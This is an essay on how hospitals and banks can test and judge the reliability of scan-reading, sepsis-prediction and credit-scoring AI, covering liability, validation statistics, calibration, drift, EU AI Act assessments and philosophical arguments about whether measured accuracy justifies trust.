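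Reed Smith advises companies to state in their contracts who is responsible for safety updates and to secure access to whatever they would need to defend a claim. The hospital would need test results, version histories and notice of any change to the model. It should also ask to see the start-up's insurance, because an indemnity is worth little if the start-up is insolvent by the time the patient sues.

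That insurance may not cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text or images. These exclusions would probably not affect a scan reader that outputs only a probability, but might affect one that drafts the radiologist's report. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a far broader "absolute" exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A hospital with such an exclusion in its professional liability policy could have no cover for the missed bleed, even if the radiologist's own error was the main cause.

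Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays out when a system performs worse than initially expected. If a chatbot that used to answer 95 per cent of questions correctly fell to 85 per cent, the policy might cover the resulting losses. An insurer can offer this without understanding the model, because it only has to measure the results. But if a scan reader has always missed 6 bleeds in 100 and its performance hasn't worsened, such a policy might pay nothing for the patient's injury. The hospital would need ordinary liability insurance without an AI exclusion to cover his claim.

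## Testing whether the system is reliable enough for its intended use

Like the performance insurers, a hospital can measure the results of scan-reading software without understanding the model. It runs the software on scans for which it knows the right answer and counts the mistakes. Finding enough scans that resemble those the software will be used on is harder, and so is deciding in advance how many mistakes of each kind would be too many.

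### The job and the alternative

A hospital can use the same scan-reading software to move suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list or to send people home before any radiologist has looked. A missed bleed causes a delay in the first use, because the radiologist still reads the scan, but may cause a death in the second. An assessor should write down the intended use, the patients and the acceptable error rates before seeing any results. Otherwise the hospital will be tempted to decide that whatever the software achieves is good enough.

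An AI system's error rate means little without an alternative to compare it with, because radiologists also miss bleeds on head scans. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compares three products on the same 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. The products found 61, 64 and 90 per cent of the 176 known bleeds. The on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had found 86 per cent, and a specialist who re-read every scan within a few days had found 95.5 per cent.

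The best product, from the Israeli company Aidoc, found 17 of the 24 bleeds that the on-call radiologist had missed. The radiologist and the product together would have found 96 per cent of the bleeds, about as many as the specialist found alone. A hospital without a second reading would therefore gain a lot from the product, while one that already has a second reading would mainly get the answer days sooner, which could matter a great deal to a patient about to go home with a bleed.

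These figures are probably slightly too favorable. The researchers assumed that a radiologist would dismiss every false alarm and accept every correct one. They also counted a scan as clear if both radiologists and all three products had cleared it, so a bleed that all five missed does not appear in the results.

The bank would otherwise use its old scorecard, so it can compare which method leads to fewer defaults for the same number of loans. But it only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so it won't discover the mistake if the score wrongly rejects the applicant. The bank could lend to a small random sample of people just below the cut-off and see how many repay. That costs money, but it gives the bank the cleanest evidence it can get.

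### Why most alarms can be wrong

Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the software flags. Specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it does not flag. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports a sensitivity of 94.5 per cent and a specificity of 95.3 per cent. Suppose the hospital's software achieves 95 per cent on both, and 100 of 10,000 scans show a bleed.

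| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16 per cent. The software has not malfunctioned. Scans without a bleed outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so a 5 per cent error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are bleeds to find. If $\pi$ is the base rate, meaning the share of scans that show a bleed, then

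$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}$$

With the same software, the share of flagged scans that really show a bleed rises to 61 per cent if 7.5 per cent of all scans show one, and to 95 per cent if half do. A buyer should therefore check what proportion of scans in the maker's test set showed a bleed. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports results from a specialist centre where 62.7 per cent of the scans showed a bleed, and the researchers warn that their figures may not apply where bleeds are rarer.

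The man in the invented case was one of the five in the bottom left of the table. A scan with no alarm has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of showing a bleed, compared with 1 in 100 before the software ran. That is reassuring enough to make a busy radiologist look less carefully, and the table does not include that risk.

### Results that did not travel

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. In 2021, a University of Michigan team tested the model on patients at its own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. According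 to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alarms were correct.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests at other hospitals produced AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83, so Epic's figure held in some places but not others. One likely cause of the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that learns from those orders can look accurate without providing any new information.

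Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 227,000 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported. The first version was a logistic regression, a fairly simple weighted sum. The second combines many decision trees and is harder to follow, but it performed better than the first at every site.

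Even so, only 13 to 26 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis when the researchers set the alarm to catch 60 per cent of cases. This required a threshold of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm would have caught only about 42 per cent of all cases there. In August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the first version.

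Software that detects brain bleeds has had similar trouble. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested RAPID ICH on 844 emergency head scans from a Danish hospital. The US clearance for that version listed a sensitivity of 89.9 per cent and a specificity of 94.3 per cent. On the hospital's scans, sensitivity was 87.3 per cent and specificity was 74 per cent.

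The lower sensitivity may be due to chance, since only 63 scans showed a bleed. But the software raised 203 false alarms, when the hospital would have expected about 45 from the clearance figure, so chance does not explain the lower specificity. Many of the false alarms came from thickened membranes and calcium deposits. Calcium deposits become more common with age, and the patients' median age was 67. A first-year trainee did better on both measures. The scans date from 2021, and the maker has since released a version with much better reported figures. A hospital buying that version now would need to run a new test.

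These results do not seem unusual given the wider literature. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that bleed detectors did worse in studies that followed patients forward in time than in studies of old scans. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found that fewer than half of the studies of sepsis models in intensive care reported any test on outside data.

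### How many local cases are enough

The safest way to run a local test is to have the software read the hospital's scans for a few months without showing its output to anyone treating the patients, because alarms change what doctors do. Wong and colleagues could not run such a silent test because their hospitals relied on the alarms. They acknowledge that an alarm may have led doctors to order the tests and drugs that made a patient count as having sepsis.

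Suppose the silent test covers 300 cases and turns up no serious error. If the true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

If a system makes no errors in $n$ test cases, the data are still compatible with an error rate of up to about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hospital that scans 20,000 heads a year could therefore see no errors in 300 test cases and still face about 200 serious errors a year.

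The rate of missed bleeds is harder to estimate, because only scans with a bleed count as cases. If 1 scan in 100 shows a bleed, 300 ordinary scans contain about three. Software that finds all three might still have a true sensitivity of only 37 per cent. To get 300 bleeds, the hospital would have to wait for 30,000 scans or search its archive for past cases. Searching the archive is quicker and good enough for a first estimate of sensitivity, though it leaves out bleeds that nobody noticed. The hospital should still measure false alarms on ordinary scans.

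### Breaking the results down by group

Software that is accurate on average can still work badly for some groups of patients. Another meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, found that commercial products caught about 95 per cent of bleeds within the brain tissue but 84 per cent of subarachnoid bleeds, which spread over the brain's surface. A hospital would also want separate results for each scanner and for patients on blood thinners.

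Samples quickly become too small when cases are divided by type of bleed or patient. Of the 256 bleeds that Järlevi and colleagues classified by type, only one was epidural, a kind that often follows a skull fracture, so their study cannot show which product is best at finding those. If a hospital has ten bleeds in patients on blood thinners and the software catches nine, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Several hospitals would have to pool their cases to learn more.

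To test whether its score treats ethnic groups differently, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act in 2026 partly for this reason. The article allows providers and deployers to use such data to find and correct bias if no other data will do, but they must strictly limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. It does not require deployers to run the test.

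Even with the data, the bank may have to choose between measures of fairness, because a score can treat two groups equally by some measures and unequally by another. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, and 100 in group A and 200 in group B would default. In both groups, the bank uses the score to refuse 60 per cent of future defaulters, and half of the people it refuses would have defaulted. But it refuses 60 of the 900 good payers in group A (7 per cent) and 120 of the 800 in group B (15 per cent), so a good payer in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused a loan.

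The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect score cannot make all three of these measures equal across groups with different default rates. Further testing cannot remove this conflict, so the bank has to decide which measure matters most. A judge in a discrimination case may disagree with its choice.

### Calibration

Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the hospital or bank sets its cut-off. Many systems also output a probability, and a user needs to know whether to take it literally. A system is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts:

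$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability and $Y = 1$ means that the event, such as a default, happened. Among borrowers with a predicted risk of 10 per cent, 10 per cent should default. In practice, an assessor groups similar predictions and compares them with what happened, as in this invented example:

| Predicted risk | Borrowers | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
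|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 21 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 54 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 138 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 291 |

The score puts the four groups in the right order, so its AUC gives no hint of the problem. But it badly underestimates risk in the bottom two rows, and a bank that set its interest rates by it would lose money there. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted rate $p_k$ and the actual rate $o_k$, weighted by the number of people $n_k$ in each group:

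$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|o_k - p_k|$$

The summary figure in this example is 3.35 percentage points, which looks harmless. But the gap in the last row of the table is 9.1 points, so the table is more useful than the summary.

Real models can be poorly calibrated too. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a Dutch model for patients seen by general practitioners. When the researchers tested a simplified version on 440 patients from a teaching hospital, it had an AUC of 0.80, but 163 of them had sepsis, 1.4 times as many as it predicted. Hospital patients are probably sicker than a general practitioner's, which might explain much of the difference. If somebody checks for poor calibration, they can often correct it easily by rescaling the predictions with local data.

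### Watching for change after deployment

A system's performance can get worse after deployment because the patients, the equipment or the way people work has changed. This is called drift, and it can happen even if nobody touches the software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alarms from Epic's first sepsis model before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of alarms rose although the hospitals had fewer patients. Some of those patients were certainly sicker, so the rise does not prove that the model had become less accurate, but staff still had more alarms to deal with.

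Counting misses is a slow way to detect that the software has got worse. Suppose the hospital sees 100 bleeds a year and the software normally misses five. If it misses ten next year, it may have got worse, but unchanged software would also miss ten or more by chance in about 3 years out of 100. The hospital would need about a year to notice that the miss rate had doubled, and then only if someone had found the misses and recorded which version read each scan. The bank may wait even longer for its borrowers to default.

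Deployers therefore also need to watch figures that change sooner. With 590 alarms a year, the hospital should see about 11 a week. If the number jumps to 25 after the hospital installs a new scanner, someone should check a sample of scans by hand. The same goes for a sudden fall, which staff are less likely to complain about.

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template instead of the compulsory one that the European Union has dropped. A provider that substantially modifies a system must also repeat the conformity assessment. Changes to a learning system are exempt if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. This exemption could cover a credit-scoring model that the scoring company retrains every month.

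### What a certificate covers

A buyer who asks about reliability may get a certificate in reply. It may concern the system's outputs, the company's procedures, or both.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews by which an organisation controls its AI. An auditor checks, for example, that the company assesses risks and follows up on problems. The auditor does not test the software on scans, and the standard sets no minimum sensitivity, so a company could earn the certificate and sell a mediocre scan reader. The certificate still has some value, because a company that keeps track of versions and complaints is more likely to notice drift. The buyer should check which products and departments the certificate covers.

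A conformity assessment is meant to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. For credit scoring, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and no outside body takes part. A bank that buys credit scores therefore receives its assurance of compliance from the company selling them.

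The scan reader faces a stricter assessment. A notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work, normally assesses it under the medical device rules and the AI Act together. The notified body can examine the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can access the model itself only as a last resort, so the assessment relies mostly on documents and test results, which is sensible because nobody can interpret the model's inner workings.

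Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who all work for Germany's accreditation body, found in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that conformity assessments vary a good deal between products. Some of the product laws that the AI Act relies on allow a procedure with no audit of the manufacturer's quality system. Others allow a procedure that consists mainly of such an audit, and the assessor must also show knowledge of the product. The 2026 amendment deals with the missing audits by adding a quality system assessment for all these products.

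The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires the provider to state the system's level in its instructions. It does not say what level is appropriate for a scan reader, so the hospital has no required minimum against which to judge the stated level.

Technical standards could eventually fill in some of the detail. The *European Commission's General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The first standard for the AI Act was EN 18286, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates its citation to 14 October.

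EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, so it changes little for a hospital that wants to know how many bleeds the software misses. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) nevertheless says that "this standard changes everything." CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a separate standard, was still a draft out for comment in May.

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, banks that use credit scores will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that the Commission's research department commissioned for EU-funded projects. The method rates the risk to each right from low to very high and does not combine the ratings, so low risks to other rights cannot hide a serious risk of discrimination. Banks are not required to use the method,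 which supplements the error counts.

| Check | Who does it | What they examine | Tests of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Outside auditor | Company procedures | None by the auditor |
| AI Act internal control, for the credit score | The provider | Its own procedures and documentation | The provider's own |
| Medical device and AI Act assessment, for the scan reader | Notified body | Procedures, documentation and test evidence | The provider's, plus the notified body's if needed |
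| Local test | Hospital or bank | Results on its own cases | Its own |

All three products in the Stockholm comparison had clearance from the US regulator and the CE mark, which European law requires for sale, but one of them missed 39 per cent of the bleeds.

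## Deciding whether measured accuracy is enough for trust

Suppose the hospital in our example tests its scan reader on its own patients, and the software finds 95 per cent of bleeds with few false alarms, but nobody can explain how. Some philosophers think the hospital now has all the grounds for trust it needs, while others think it still lacks the most important ones. They often argue about whether anyone can assess trustworthiness independently of accuracy, which combines three questions: whether trustworthiness and accuracy are different properties, whether anyone can judge a system trustworthy without data on its performance, and whether an inaccurate system can be trustworthy.

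### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone showed how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs to argue that critics of opaque software demand explanations that medicine has often done without. Doctors use these drugs because experience and trials show that they work. Treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong.

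London concluded that where doctors know little about causes, putting explanation ahead of accuracy hurts patients, because less accurate software misses more disease. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) compares this reasoning to John Rawls's account of criminal trials, under which a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough.

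London would allow a system only for the specific tasks it has been tested on, and would want it rechecked regularly. These conditions matter more for software than for aspirin, because aspirin's active ingredient has not changed since 1899, while evidence about software goes out of date as the software and its surroundings change. That is a reason to test software more often, but it doesn't undermine London's main point that measured accuracy can justify trusting a system nobody can fully explain.

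Computer scientists have a similar argument. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, writes that if trust is "simply confidence that a model will perform well", a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. People sometimes quote this as his own view, but he also considers other meanings of trust. For example, a police force might trust a crime forecast to be accurate but not to correct for racial bias in the data.

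Lipton also points out that it matters which cases a model gets right. If the scan reader fails only on scans that radiologists also misread, the hospital loses nothing by handing it the job. If it misses bleeds that any radiologist would see, a person should keep checking. Two products with the same sensitivity could differ in which bleeds they miss.

One of London's examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the data, these patients did die less often, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the score to decide who could wait would have put them in danger. London replies that the model correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needed that care. He is right, but a direct test would have meant withholding intensive treatment from people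 with asthma and counting the deaths. Researchers found the problem by reading a simpler model trained on the same data, at no risk to anyone. This seems to me a better argument for interpretable models than any appeal to patients' trust, because it shows that they can reveal a fault that a hospital could not safely test for.

### How much accuracy an explanation costs

London's warning matters in practice only if interpretable systems are less accurate. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although many people assume there is one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should use black boxes for high-stakes decisions, partly because simple models often do about as well when each input has a clear meaning.

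Whether a simple model can match a complex one probably depends heavily on the kind of data. A credit score uses inputs such as income and missed payments, so a scorecard can compete with a neural network. Nobody has a workable scorecard for the quarter of a million brightness values in a slice of a CT scan. Epic's second, more complex sepsis model outperformed its first, although the type of model may not be the only reason. The bank should build and compare both kinds of model before it accepts that it has to choose between accuracy and explainability.

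Doctors may not use an opaque system even where it is more accurate, and then its accuracy saves no lives. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that favouring interpretability is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, which gives designers a reason to build them. But this argument depends on doctors' current preferences, which good trial results might change.

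### Computational reliabilism

The most developed defence of relying on opaque systems is computational reliabilism, from Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). It builds on reliabilism, an older theory of knowledge under which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the older theory with two birdwatchers who both identify a bird correctly. The expert recognises it but could not describe exactly how, while the novice guesses. Under reliabilism, only the expert's belief is justified, and a radiologist can likewise be justified in believing the scan reader without knowing how it works.

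Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace measured accuracy as a reason for trust. If a second program explains the scan reader's output, the radiologist needs a reason to believe the second program, and explaining that one would require a third. This is a good objection to relying on post-hoc explanations alone, but it does not apply to an interpretable scorecard, which needs no second program to explain it.

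The radiologist still needs to know that the process is reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes three kinds of evidence, which he calls reliability indicators:

| Indicator | What it covers | Example for the scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, coding, maintenance, tolerance of new conditions | Results on the hospital's own scans |
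| Scientific practice | How the designers built the field's concepts and theories into the system | Whether the training labels match what radiologists mean by a bleed |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication, trials and scrutiny by different communities | Independent trials and open discussion of failures |

Accuracy belongs in the first row, so the theory requires much more than a good test result. Durán applies it to a neural network that two researchers trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. He denies that the network was reliable, because its designers used no theory of what leads people to commit crimes. Critics suggested that it had mostly learned to detect smiles.

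However, Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, say that the same network "can be deemed reliable" but cannot be trusted. Both papers reject the network, but they use "reliable" in different senses. Being usually right is not enough for trust. Reliability may be enough if it also means being scientifically sound, but the hospital cannot establish that with an accuracy test alone. Under either meaning, computational reliabilism gives people a reason to believe some outputs they cannot explain, but it does not show that accuracy is enough for trust.

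Durán and Jongsma say that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting. Suppose a system reliably identifies the chemotherapy dose most likely to shrink a tumour. A patient might reasonably prefer a lower dose with milder side effects, and the system's accuracy does not settle which dose she should have.

### Rare errors and the choice of cases

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that one sufficiently bad error can destroy the case for relying on a system, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software had reserved. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Durán also describes NarxCare, which US doctors use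 to assess the risk of opioid misuse. It flagged a patient partly because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

Durán replies that people should find out what caused an error before they give up on the system. An error that does not recur under similar conditions may have been bad luck. If it does recur, they should either stop relying on the system while those conditions hold, as with face recognition when people wear masks, or replace the evidence that misled them. He admits that his rules will probably not cover every case.

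Many neural networks return the same output whenever they receive the same scan, so running one scan twice would be a poor test for bad luck. The hospital should try scans from similar patients instead. The reply is still broadly convincing, because doctors prescribe drugs with rare, fatal side effects while avoiding them in patients known to be at risk. Humphreys is right that an average error rate doesn't show how serious the errors are, but the hospital can count grave errors separately.

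A harder problem, which Buijsman raises in an earlier paper, is choosing the cases over which to measure a system's reliability. The man with the headache belongs to the group of all patients who have head scans, but also to smaller groups, such as patients who have had a fall, patients of his age, and patients scanned on a particular machine. The software may have a different error rate for each group. If the hospital narrows the group until it contains only him, the error rate is 100 per cent, which is no use for deciding anything in advance.

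A range that is too broad can be just as misleading. Smart and colleagues describe how dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light. This works well until they reach a pool of oil, which polarises light more strongly, and they land in it and get stuck.

No formula gives the right range of cases over which to measure accuracy. The range should be no wider than the intended use, and the number of available cases limits how finely the hospital can divide them. Within those limits, the hospital should check accuracy in any group where doctors have reason to expect problems.

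### Two systems and 10,000 patients

Suppose the hospital can choose between two systems and has tested both on the same 10,000 patients. System A is opaque and system B is interpretable. One patient in ten takes blood thinners.

| | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients on blood thinners | 200 (20%) | 60 (6%) |
| 9,000 other patients | 100 (1.1%) | 540 (6%) |
| All 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 600 (6%) |

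Overall, A makes half as many errors as B (bottom row). But A is more than three times as likely as B to be wrong about a patient on blood thinners, so she would choose B. By London's rule, the tests support using A for the 9,000 other patients but not for those on blood thinners. If the hospital uses B for that group and A for everyone else, it can expect $100 + 60 = 160$ errors, far fewer than with either system alone.

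To do this, the hospital has to know which patients take blood thinners, but not why A fails on them. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Maya Krishnan similarly argues that people can find discriminatory results by comparing outcomes between groups, without an explanation of the model. Even a test on 300 patients would probably reveal the problem, with about six errors expected among the 30 patients on blood thinners and about three among the other 270.

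But someone has to think to make the comparison. If A failed on an unusual combination of age, implant and scanner, the hospital might see only the reassuring 3 per cent. An expert could inspect an interpretable system's rules directly and might find a bad one that nobody had thought to test for.

The ranking also depends on who comes to the hospital. If a share $g$ of patients take blood thinners, A's overall error rate is

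$$0.20g + 0.011(1-g)$$

A's error rate equals B's 6 per cent when $g$ is about 26 per cent. At a heart clinic where half the patients take blood thinners, A would be wrong in about 10.6 per cent of cases and B would be more accurate. It therefore makes little sense to call A "more accurate" without saying for which patients.

Humphreys would ask how serious the errors are. Blood thinners make bleeding more dangerous, so suppose an error on a patient who takes them does $w$ times as much harm as any other error. A's total harm is then $100 + 200w$ and B's is $540 + 60w$, so B does less harm if $w$ is more than about 3.1. It could easily be that high if most of the errors are missed bleeds.

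Lipton's point about human mistakes could change the conclusion again. If radiologists working alone misread 25 per cent of scans from patients on blood thinners, A would be an improvement even for those patients, although B would be a bigger one.

Buijsman would object that the table counts the systems' errors, whereas patients are harmed by errors in the final decisions. Doctors might catch none of A's errors because they see only a probability. B would then do as well overall if they caught half of its errors without overruling its correct outputs. He thinks good explanations should help doctors do this, but concedes that the evidence is limited and that common explanation methods have made little difference in experiments. The hospital would need to test doctors and software together before choosing B for this reason.

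### Relying on a machine and trusting a doctor

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, would say that neither A nor B can be trustworthy, however few errors it makes. In his example, a thief notices that a homeowner goes out at nine every Monday and relies on her to do so again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A man with a chronic illness who trusts his doctor of 15 years does more than predict what she will do.

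Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Russell Hardin says it adds the belief that the other person takes your interests into account because they are yours. Annette Baier says trust is reliance on the other person's goodwill. Others say that trusting people involves judging that they ought to do something, so that they deserve blame if they fail. Hatherley argues that software meets none of these conditions, because it has no motives and nobody could sensibly blame it for a missed bleed. He prefers the term "reliable AI".

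Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that at least one philosophical account of trust does allow medical AI to be trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi describe one of several candidates, from Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, on which trusting a system means relying on it without monitoring it. On this account, a radiologist who has stopped checking the scan reader trusts it in the full sense. This counters the claim that trust in software is impossible, but a hospital might well want its radiologists to have less of that kind of trust.

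Much of this dispute is about what "trustworthiness" means. Software can have some of it if the word means whatever justifies relying on something. If trustworthiness requires goodwill, no test could ever show that software has it, and the hospital still has to decide whether to use the software.

Hatherley's practical worry is more serious. If AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors may have a duty to defer to it, and patients will then depend on something that cannot care about them. He accepts that a thermometer poses no such threat, because the patient still trusts the doctor who interprets it. Scan-reading software is like a thermometer as long as the radiologist reads the scan herself and can disagree with the software. If the hospital expects her to approve whatever the software reports, the patient loses the benefit of her own judgment, even if his diagnosis is more likely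 to be correct.

### Believing an output and acting on it

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify people in believing an output they cannot explain, but deny that it can morally justify a decision with serious consequences for someone. For example, US courts use a score to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. The score may be right about the rate of rearrest among 10,000 similar prisoners, but a prisoner cannot present it with new information or mitigating circumstances. They argue that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge, and that someone must answer for it. They recommend meeting these requirements with a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around the software.

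Someone who thinks measured accuracy is enough for trust can agree with most of this, because the bank can set up an appeals process and name a responsible manager without explaining its credit score. But such a process has limits, as Buijsman argues. The loan applicant can use it to show that the bank recorded her income wrongly, but she cannot argue that the score gives too much weight to her debts unless someone can tell her how much weight it gives them.

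Some philosophers also think that professionals must be able to give reasons for what they do. Buijsman cites Berman Chan, who argues that respect for a patient's dignity and autonomy requires a doctor to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. London replies that doctors often rely on experience they cannot put into words, and that the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones. Buijsman answers that other people can at least examine an imperfect reason and reject it.

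Whether accuracy can serve as a reason depends on what the person wants to know. A doctor might tell a patient, "This software is right for 99 per cent of people like you, and it found no bleed." That is a good reason to think he can safely go home. If a loan officer tells an applicant that the score predicts most defaults, the applicant has a reason to believe the prediction but still doesn't know what counted against her.

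Buijsman proposes arranging the work so that people can explain the decision even if nobody can explain the system. He describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to an employee, who decides without the software's help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from that employee. The bank could approve high scores automatically and have a loan officer assess the other applications without seeing the score. The applicant would get a real reason, but the bank would need more staff, and their decisions on those difficult cases might be less accurate than the score.

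He also describes a Swedish breast screening trial in which one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. If a hospital followed this model for head scans, the software could flag a possible bleed but could not be used to rule one out. The man with the headache might still have gone home if the radiologist had missed the bleed herself, but the software's low probability could not have influenced her.

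### Trust in the people behind the system

Another response to Hatherley is that people who speak of trusting AI really trust its designers and developers. Durán and Pozzi attribute this view to the philosopher Margit Sutrop. It avoids the problem of motives, because designers and developers have motives. In *Before and beyond trust* (2022), Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues would put less effort into encouraging trust, which can leave patients vulnerable, and concentrate on making reliance safe through strong, enforceable regulation. They think that trust could develop from there.

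This approach suits the loan applicant, who cannot test the credit score herself. Without knowing anything about the model, she can ask whether the scoring company publishes independent tests, whether the bank corrects its mistakes, and whether a regulator has taken action against either of them.

The character of the people involved cannot replace measurement, however. Honest and careful engineers might have built the product that missed 39 per cent of the bleeds in Stockholm, and a hospital with an excellent complaints department might have bought it. A firm that has repeatedly misled its customers might sell a very accurate product. Character matters most when a buyer has to take someone's word for something. A hospital that had not tested Epic's first sepsis model itself had little evidence except Epic's optimistic figures. The less a deployer can check for itself, the more it needs an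 honest provider and a regulator that punishes false claims.

### Which answers survive

Trustworthiness and accuracy are different properties. The pneumonia model made accurate predictions but would have been dangerous if used to decide which patients could wait. Measured accuracy is enough for trust only if trust means just confidence in performance and the test measures performance on the right task and the right people.

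Without performance data, people can sometimes reject a system but can rarely approve one. A bank can reject a scorecard that deducts points for an applicant's religion as soon as someone reads it. But reading even a sensible scorecard will not reveal how many borrowers will default. The main exceptions are programs whose correct output follows from a rule, such as one that calculates the interest on a loan, because a programmer can prove that the program follows the rule.

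*Trust in AI* (2022) goes further and argues that observing a system's behaviour is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. The claim that observation is necessary holds up well, apart from those exceptions. Whether it is sufficient is more doubtful, because a system with a 1 per cent error rate could still get 300 cases in a row right. The paper itself acknowledges that interpretability can reduce the amount of data people need.

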